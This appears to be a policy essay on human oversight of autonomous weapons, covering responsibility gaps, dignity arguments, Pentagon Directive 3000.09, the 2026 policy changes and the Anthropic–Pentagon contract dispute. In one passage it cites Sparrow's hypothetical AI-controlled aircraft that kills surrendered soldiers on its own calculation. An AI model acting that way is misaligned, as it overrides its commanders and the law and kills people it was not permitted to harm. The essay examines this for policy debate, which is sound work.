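Oversight also takes time, which a ship under missile attack may not have. A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at five metres until it is about 27 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about a minute and a half, and at 900 in about half a minute. If eight of the faster ones arrive together, a person approving each shot has less than four seconds per missile, and will either approve too late or approve by reflex.

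The Patriot shootings show the limits of this argument. Automatic engagement makes sense against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but over Iraq friendly aircraft far outnumbered incoming missiles, so a rare misclassification was more likely to get a friendly aircraft shot down. Crews can switch modes as conditions change, so someone with time to think can decide when the automatic mode is justified, even if nobody has time to approve each shot.

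If a drone may attack only while its operator can intervene, an enemy can protect a vehicle by jamming the link. Ukraine's last-mile guidance largely avoids this problem because, once the pilot has locked on to a target, losing the link removes only the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds. The case for letting a drone attack without a link is weaker when the drone goes on to look for its own target, since the operator has not checked that target. A force that makes such a drone break off when it loses the link has to accept losing some attacks.

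A system's accuracy can also be an argument against human supervision. If a system alone is right 92% of the time and a person using it is right only 79% of the time, removing the person seems likely to prevent mistakes in conditions like those of the test. A person may still be useful when something happens that the testers did not include, such as a school opening inside a military compound. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which statistically combining the separate judgments of people and algorithms produced better results than either alone. That works best when the person judges before learning what the machine concluded.

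### Control before launch

Those who favour less supervision often reply that people can exercise control earlier. Engineers decide what a weapon can recognise, testers measure how often it fails, senior officials choose whether to field it, and a commander limits the area, the time and the type of target. On this view, people have already made the important decisions by the time the weapon is flying.

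The debate usually centers on "meaningful human control", which means that people must have more than a nominal part in the use of force. Scholars disagree about what it requires. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that meaningful human control is the wrong standard for highly autonomous systems because it assumes that someone manages every step.

They propose "meaningful human command" instead, an idea borrowed from the way armies direct people. Australian military doctrine describes control as authority over part of what subordinate units do, including how they carry out orders. Command is broader and includes responsibility, decision-making and leadership. Under "mission command", which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, then leaves subordinates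 to work out the method. A general can therefore command a battalion without approving each shot.

The comparison is less convincing for machines. Mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of an order and can notice when it no longer makes sense. A lieutenant sent to destroy a barracks can see children in the yard and hold fire, but a missile aimed at the same building will hit it unless its designers anticipated that situation. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

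Critics of early control say it stretches the word "control". The objection is fair when a drone searches a road for hours, because the commander cannot change the outcome if a bus appears. It is much weaker for a short missile flight toward a lone warship, because the commander has already accepted almost every outcome still possible at launch. "Control" seems accurate as long as the limits exclude the attacks the commander would have wanted to stop; otherwise, the commander has only accepted a risk.

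Moving decisions earlier gives people more time, but they still need the other conditions. Testers need examples the developers did not choose, officials need enough knowledge to question the results, and someone must be able to delay the weapon. At Minab, planners had days before the first strike and years to correct the database, but the analyst's 2019 note did not reach them.

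## Responsibility and dignity: reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a drone finds and attacks enemy soldiers without anyone's approval. Long trials, in realistic conditions and with people trying to trick it, have proved that it makes fewer mistakes than the infantry it would replace. In 1,000 attacks, the infantry wrongly kill 20 civilians and the drone wrongly kills five. No real weapon has passed such a test, but assuming that one has removes the objections that depend on mistakes or unforeseeable effects. The remaining question is whether there is any other reason to require human judgment.

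The ICRC makes the same distinction between objections to autonomous weapons, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Some rest on the limits of technology and could disappear as it improves, while others are ethical and hold whatever the technology can do. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked the UN Human Rights Council whether letting autonomous weapons determine whom to kill would be wrong in itself, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If so, he wrote, no level of technical performance could justify using them. Campaigners still rely on objections of this kind. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots cited both accountability and human dignity when they called for a treaty.

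### Arkin's case for the better weapon

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that better performance could be a decisive reason to use autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argues that a ban would be premature because robots might follow humanitarian law more consistently than people do in the confusion of battle, though he thinks research still has to show this.

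Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger, or to avenge a friend. A robot has no such motives and does not need to protect itself. Heyns, who does not support these weapons, gives the example of a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter. The soldier may shoot at once to survive, but a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. People also cover for each other. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

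Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", a program that stores the law and the commander's orders as constraints and blocks any attack that would break them. The governor would depend on the rest of the system for its information, so if the recogniser had classified a ferry as a warship, the governor would let the attack go ahead.

Arkin suggests that there may even be a moral requirement to develop such weapons. Some human rights groups have argued similarly that a force with precise bombs should use them rather than less discriminating ones. With the invented figures above, a general who keeps using infantry accepts 15 extra civilian deaths in every 1,000 attacks and owes the victims' families a reason.

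The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that a machine that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than people do could advise a soldier instead of replacing one. This is a good answer in many situations. If the drone may attack only when its software recommends an attack and a person agrees, the person might prevent some of the five wrongful deaths but cannot add to them. Asaro adds that an operator at a distant screen is already free of much of the fear that leads soldiers to make mistakes.

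The drawback is that the person will reject some genuine targets. Arkin's case is strongest when a jammed link or a fast attack makes human approval impossible.

Fewer mistakes per attack also may not reduce wrongful deaths, because there may be more attacks. Heyns warns that governments may go to war more readily when they risk none of their own troops. If the drone made 5,000 attacks where the infantry would have made 1,000, it would kill 25 civilians instead of 20. But remotely piloted aircraft and long-range missiles also spare the attacker's troops, so this worry is a reason to be cautious about going to war, but does little to support requiring human approval of each attack.

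### Who answers for a wrongful death

Five civilians in the example still die wrongly, and their families may want to know who is to blame. With some machines, two philosophers have argued, nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. Combined, their argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
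2. A machine that learns while it is in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. So nobody can fairly answer for some of what such a machine does.
4. In a just war, somebody must be able to answer for each killing.
5. So armed forces should not use such machines to kill.

Matthias illustrates the link between control and responsibility with a candle. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For a more complicated machine, the manual provides this knowledge by describing what the machine will do, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility.

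Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, then uses the records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer had chosen a sensible method. The error came from data the rover collected after landing.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow would excuse the programmers if they had warned buyers of the system's limits, or if the system had learned to make choices they could not predict, much as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. He would excuse the commander because the orders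 influenced the machine's choice without determining it. He thinks punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that people took seriously.

Sparrow argues that an army owes its enemies at least the assurance that someone will answer for their deaths. He thinks killing them without that assurance treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

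The argument is weakest in claiming that real weapons escape human control in the required sense. The drone in the thought experiment must have a frozen model, since its trial results would not stay valid if the model kept learning. Its commander knows roughly how often it kills the wrong person, but not when it will do so. Matthias thinks knowing this rate does not help, because it does not rule out a particular error. But artillery commanders also know roughly how often shells land off target and not which ones will, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible for those that do. Whoever launches the drone seems responsible in the same way, for accepting a known risk.

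Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon like a dumb one, although its selling point is that it chooses its own targets. The objection is fair for the machine he has in mind, which has something like its own beliefs and desires. A frozen recogniser has neither, and Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. An agent built on a general-purpose model is closer to the machine he describes.

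Even then, the people who deploy the machine may remain responsible. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were undoubtedly responsible when their rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around Uganda and sent them to kill. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. This argument is convincing for a reckless commander, but less so for one who launches a well-tested drone that does something nobody expected.

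Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in that kind of case, but deny that this is a reason to forbid the weapon. They compare it to a properly designed bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. The deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed to make the bridge survive such a flood could have done more good elsewhere. Similarly, a company that sells a useful drug may owe compensation for a rare side effect without having done anything wrong. On this account, regulators must set a standard, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon within its limits. Anyone who neglects these duties is to blame for the result.

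Simpson and Müller set two conditions on the standard. Autonomous weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Lowering the average risk may not be enough if some people end up in more danger. In an example they borrow, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes the risk five times as high for 1 million of the people, which seems unfair despite the lower total. Similarly, the drone would be objectionable if it made townspeople much safer but put shepherds, whose sticks look like rifles, in more danger than infantry would.

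Shared blame is already normal in war. After an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none, but few critics concluded that gunships are inherently unethical. Sparrow allows for such cases and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. However, when many people share responsibility, it can also disappear, as in the dispute over who should have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

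Heyns suggests that armed forces could assign responsibility in advance or divide it among the people involved, and that they could record every lethal attack and review the recording. He also suggests relying more on the responsibility of states, which can owe an explanation and compensation even when no individual has committed a crime. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. This would give victims' families someone to hold to account. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and a criminal court would still look for fault.

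None of these remedies requires a person to approve each shot, and approval does not guarantee that the person is responsible. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the marking is wrong. Someone who approves targets without enough time or information mainly gives others somebody to blame, and Asaro thinks such a person may be no better than an automaton.

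The responsibility argument does not rule out homing missiles, and Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A homing missile follows fixed rules to reach a target that a person chose. If it turns toward a decoy and hits a house, investigators can ask whether the crew was careless and, if not, treat the deaths as an accident. They could treat the accurate drone in much the same way, although it picks its own targets, because its commander knew the risk. The responsibility gap therefore depends on performance more than it first appears to. It is widest for weapons that keep learning in the field, which armed forces already have reason to avoid because nobody can predict their behavior.

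### Being killed by something that cannot grasp killing

Heyns's other objection would stand even if there were always somebody to blame. He believes a human must make any decision to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of each life lost. He writes that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. This objection applies to the killing of enemy soldiers, which the law permits, as well as civilians. Asaro similarly argues for a duty not to let a machine start an attack unless a person has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case". He would keep this rule even if machines measurably outperformed people.

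The reasoning is that killing is justified only if someone has understood that a life is at stake and judged that there is good enough reason to take it. A recogniser that compares an image with a target profile has no such understanding. On this view, the soldier is wronged when the drone kills him, even if an infantryman could lawfully have shot him.

One objection is that shells and mines do not understand killing either. Sparrow argued in a later article that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to that article, calls this difference "illusory".

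Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that some older weapons are wrong for the same reason. Heyns gives this as one reason for the ban on landmines. Sparrow writes that when an army uses mines, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Defenders can also answer that it is enough for the person using the weapon to have the understanding. A gunner who shells a trench knows that there are people in it and has decided to kill them, and the shell only carries out that decision.

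This second answer does not rule out firing a homing missile at a ship that the missile's crew has found. The Neptune operator did not know the sailors on the *Moskva*, but chose to attack that ship with its crew on board. If a navy sent the same missile to search a stretch of sea for any cruiser, nobody would have chosen to attack the particular ship it found. Asaro accordingly counts "certain guided missiles" among the precursors of autonomous weapons.

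The distinction is harder to maintain on land. Suppose one officer shells a trench that scouts have reported as occupied, and another sends the accurate drone to the same trench for ten minutes to kill any soldiers there. Neither knows who is in the trench, and both have decided that killing those people is justified. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, it also forbids the shelling and the missile strike that sank the *Moskva*. If it requires only a human decision about the attack as a whole, it permits the drone.

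A middle position is more plausible. As the area grows and the time lengthens, the officer's decision is less about particular people and more about a category. Dignity is then a reason to limit area and time, separate from unpredictability, and it holds even for a weapon that makes no mistakes. It does not apply to a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since the missiles carry no people.

Heyns treats dignity as an overriding consideration, which is difficult to accept when putting it first would mean 15 more civilian deaths. A villager could reasonably prefer a small risk from a machine to a larger one from frightened soldiers. Dignity is more persuasive as one reason among others, particularly where requiring human approval has few drawbacks.

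A related argument concerns mercy. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he once held his fire because an enemy soldier was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. The law allowed him to shoot, and a drone that shot the man would have counted as accurate. Wood and Rebera argue that a system can correctly identify a legitimate target and still miss a reason not to attack it, because developers cannot train it on every such reason. Heyns fears that armies would lose the possibility of mercy if they replaced soldiers with machines that only met the legal minimum.

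However, Heyns acknowledges that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel. Nobody has measured which happens more often. A homing missile cannot show mercy after launch, but a person can decide not to fire it.

### Duties that fall on people

Asaro also bases his rule on the law. Humanitarian law assumes that the people who fight will interpret its rules, weigh the consequences and sometimes show compassion. A machine cannot have a legal duty or be guilty of breaking one. Asaro concludes that commanders may give the authority to kill to a responsible human subordinate, whom they must then supervise, but not to a machine. Heyns adds that a 1907 Hague Convention requires combatants "to be commanded by a person".

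The duties stay with people, but people often use machines to fulfil them. A pilot who must avoid a hospital may rely on satellite guidance to do it. The law therefore requires whoever launches a weapon to be able to fulfil these duties with it, and an accurate drone might make this easier than a rifle does. A drone launched by an officer also has a person in command of it.

Asaro's best example of the need for interpretation is a civilian who joins the fighting and so loses protection from attack for as long as that lasts. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as joining the fighting only if it is likely to cause enough harm, it would cause that harm directly, and its purpose is to support one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain. These tests are hard for a machine or a soldier to apply, but investigators can often establish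 afterwards what the man was doing, so testers could count a machine's mistakes.

Proportionality is different because it involves a value judgment. There is no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Heyns notes that lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". A target's value also changes. A bridge that hardly matters on Monday may be vital on Tuesday, when an enemy division is about to cross it. Asaro argues that commanders partly set these values by making the judgments.

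This limits the thought experiment. Testers can find out whether a dead man was a civilian, but they have no similar way to find out whether three civilian deaths were excessive for an attack on a fuel depot. They could ask a panel of experienced officers, and the drone's judgments might match the panel's more often than the average officer's do. But the drone would then be reproducing the panel's values, including any undue willingness to accept civilian deaths.

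*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the view that machines are unsuited to moral judgment. It attributes this view to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. The first objection is a problem for Arkin's governor but less so for learned systems, because neural networks can learn distinctions that their trainers cannot write down, as Matthias observed in 2004. A language model can now draft the case for and against a strike. That does not show that it can act for the right reasons, but the officer who launches a weapon can have those reasons even if the weapon does not.

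People can still delegate the measurable parts of the assessment. Software can estimate how many civilians are near a target and find the munition that endangers the fewest. A person then decides how much harm the target would justify. Heyns reports a similar proposal, in which commanders would make the proportionality judgment, at least at first, and leave other tasks to the machine. For example, an officer could allow a drone to attack a tank only if it detects no civilians within 100 metres. The order remains sound only while the tank's importance and the surroundings stay roughly as the officer assumed.

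A homing missile passes this test because its operator can weigh the expected harm to civilians before firing at a particular target. An autonomous missile sent after warships in an empty sea could also pass, since there may be no civilians to harm. If a drone searched a town all day, each target it found would require a new comparison, and the officer could not have made all of them in advance.

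## Human-in-the-loop requirements in policy, law and contracts

In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen points out that no American policy required a person to approve every attack, though many people believe one does. He quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones and said in February 2021 that Pentagon policy obliged the military to keep a human in the decision cycle. He also quotes General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, who two months later described the same limit for lethal attacks on people and thought it was well within current policy.

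In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official maintains that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. But the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, which sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon and is responsible for the result, but that definition is loose enough to include a minefield, since a person lays it.

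### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

DoD requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

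Judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. An officer who checks the shipping in a stretch of sea and then sends a missile to search that area for warships has exercised judgment, even without approving the particular ship it hits.

Other clauses make the phrase more concrete. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its users intended. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do. None of these clauses requires a radio link to the weapon or a person watching during the attack.

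A flexible rule works better than a fixed one for situations that need different amounts of supervision, such as a ship's crew with half a minute to stop a missile and a drone team hunting trucks near a town. But outsiders can hardly tell when the Pentagon has broken the rule, because the officials who apply it also decide what is appropriate.

### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

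Before the US Army could develop a drone that searches a zone for armoured vehicles and attacks them without a radio link, officials would have to verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the drone will stay within the intended area and time. They would also have to check that its targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else in the zone, and that the testing plans are rigorous enough given the harm a mistake could do. Lawyers would also have to complete a preliminary review.

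Before the drone is fielded, the officials must confirm that tests have assessed it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or input data that could cause failures. Such monitoring could catch the kind of change that made the Ukrainian Avengers team's roadside models less useful.

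In 2022, Allen asked whether every retraining of a model would need a new review, which he feared could make the procedure impossible to complete. He suggested that officials approve the process for retraining and testing a model, and list the changes that would trigger another review. The 2023 version of the directive requires a new review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. If the army retrained its drone on better pictures of the same vehicles, the approval would probably still hold. If it retrained the drone to attack supply trucks, officials would have to review it again. They would compare the drone with the version they approved, so many small changes could add up to a substantial change, provided somebody keeps track of them.

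### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
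- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as a jammer does.

The army's drone would be exempt from the extra review if an operator supervised it while it shot down other drones approaching a base. It would lose the exemption if the army also set it to attack the soldiers who launched them. Pelini's job was to counter drones, so the kind of weapon he believed policy forbade is one that policy allows without the extra review.

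Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for non-exempt weapons in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the requirement to allow human judgment, which is in a separate part of the directive. The directive does not define "urgent military need", and the officials who can request a waiver are those who would otherwise conduct the reviews.

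It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2022 Allen wrote that no part of the department had even tried, and he took this as a sign of how demanding the review is. Another possible explanation is that the armed forces bought little that needed the review for years, because homing missiles are normally semi-autonomous and defensive guns like Phalanx have their own exemption.

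Laws passed for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 fiscal years require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress of any waiver. These laws let members of Congress object, but they do not give Congress a veto or require a person to approve attacks.

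### Software that only recommends targets

The senior review does not apply to decision-support software such as Maven, but the Pentagon's general guidance on responsible AI does. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in real operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the software after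 deployment.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at such an early stage that the team might not yet have planned the monitoring. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps to teach these guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department has signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, but that they are "not a department instruction".

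### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These aims can conflict, and the Pentagon's updated directive has to serve both while respecting the chain of command. The memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force. Its only reference to human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes human-on-the-loop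 rather than human-in-the-loop control.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American or allied troops. He added that an enemy might provoke such an accident on purpose, since a host country that lost civilians to an American drone could close its bases to US forces. Unlike in an ordinary malfunction, the enemy would gain more from the political damage than from the drone missing its target. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him.

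Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and ran some of the experiments on automation bias, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. This is reasonable, since commanders do not want weapons that hit their own side, but that concern gives them no reason to keep a person involved once a weapon is reliable. Horowitz wanted Congress to settle the matter by legally requiring human decisions about the use of force.

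Analysts also disagreed about how much the update should change. CSIS wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that directs other weapons. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a more modest update of the existing definitions. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner the week of the deadline, urged the Pentagon to focus on building human control into the systems themselves, since better definitions would not be enough.

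The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive had become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, in which case it would still have to notify the defence committees.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has continued to organise its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists cover career paths, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not the rules on human judgment.

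### The targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, adding a chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon has not released the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it for a report that NDTV republished.

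When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future and also describes current practice as having a human in the loop.

The assurance is weaker than it sounds, however. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical. If going to war with Iran counts as critical but choosing the 700th target of the first day does not, the statement could be true even if software chose most of the targets. The word "AI" may also exclude older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun. Most importantly, the official was describing the department's current practice, which it could change without breaking any public rule.

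The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The update to Directive 3000.09 would have been an obvious place for them.

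### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could turn parts of the Pentagon's policy into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but would also make the senior review a legal requirement.

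The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to NOTUS, it does not explain what that judgment would look like. Its requirements for the machines are more specific. They would have to allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them, including through a fail-safe that restores manual control. They would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. These records could help investigators reconstruct a mistake like the one at Minab.

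If the requirements apply as broadly as Liang's summary suggests, the bill would be stricter than the directive. If senior officials approve it, the directive allows a missile that nobody can contact after launch to search an area for targets, which leaves humans out of the loop. The bill would require a person on the loop who could intervene, though neither requires anyone to approve each attack.

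The draft's only absolute rule forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee also wants a database of failures and near misses, and it gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so the office could lack the staff to do the work.

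The House committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves the details to officials. As of early December 2026, none of these rules appeared to have become law. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the final bill as pending. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would support the new drone command.

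### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful use"

Companies can also impose limits through their contracts. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better technology could resolve the reliability concern but would not necessarily remove the case for human final decisions, although Anthropic could also hold that position for practical reasons, such as the value of a second check.

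The Pentagon held that a supplier should not limit what the armed forces may lawfully do. A force that depends on a model during a campaign has good reason to worry about losing access to it for some purposes. Elected leaders and the officers under them also answer to the public for military decisions in a way that a company's executives do not. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, so that a chief executive could not interrupt a war.

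The weakness in the Pentagon's case is that its proposed alternative, "any lawful use," guarantees a human decision only if the law requires one. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's clause would have added a limit that no other rule imposed, at least for attacks that used Claude.

On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection alone does not show that, since a government can refuse to let a supplier set limits and still set strict ones itself. But the Pentagon had not announced any new limits of its own when it rejected Anthropic's.

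The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither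 court was deciding how much human control a weapon needs.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published part of the text. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause resembles Anthropic's restriction but has much less effect. It may apply in few cases, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each attack.

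OpenAI also maintains that the agreement refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract's requirements. That would preserve the existing testing and review requirements, but the existing policy does not require human approval. OpenAI runs the models only on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones, which keeps them out of the weapon itself. However, a model on a server could still send orders to a drone if the military connected the two.

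The June memorandum turned the government's side of the dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people regard the termination clause as a response to Anthropic. It is unclear whether a written limit on use, without a technical means of switching the model off, would count as the ability to prevent its use, so suppliers that insist on such limits may risk losing their contracts.

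### What other governments ask for

American allies use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while a related document from the same ministry uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care and clear human responsibility, closely following the Pentagon's AI principles. None of these phrases requires a person in the loop, since a commander who sets the area, time and target type before launch could claim to meet any of them. Whether that claim is convincing depends on how well those limits account for what the weapon will encounter.

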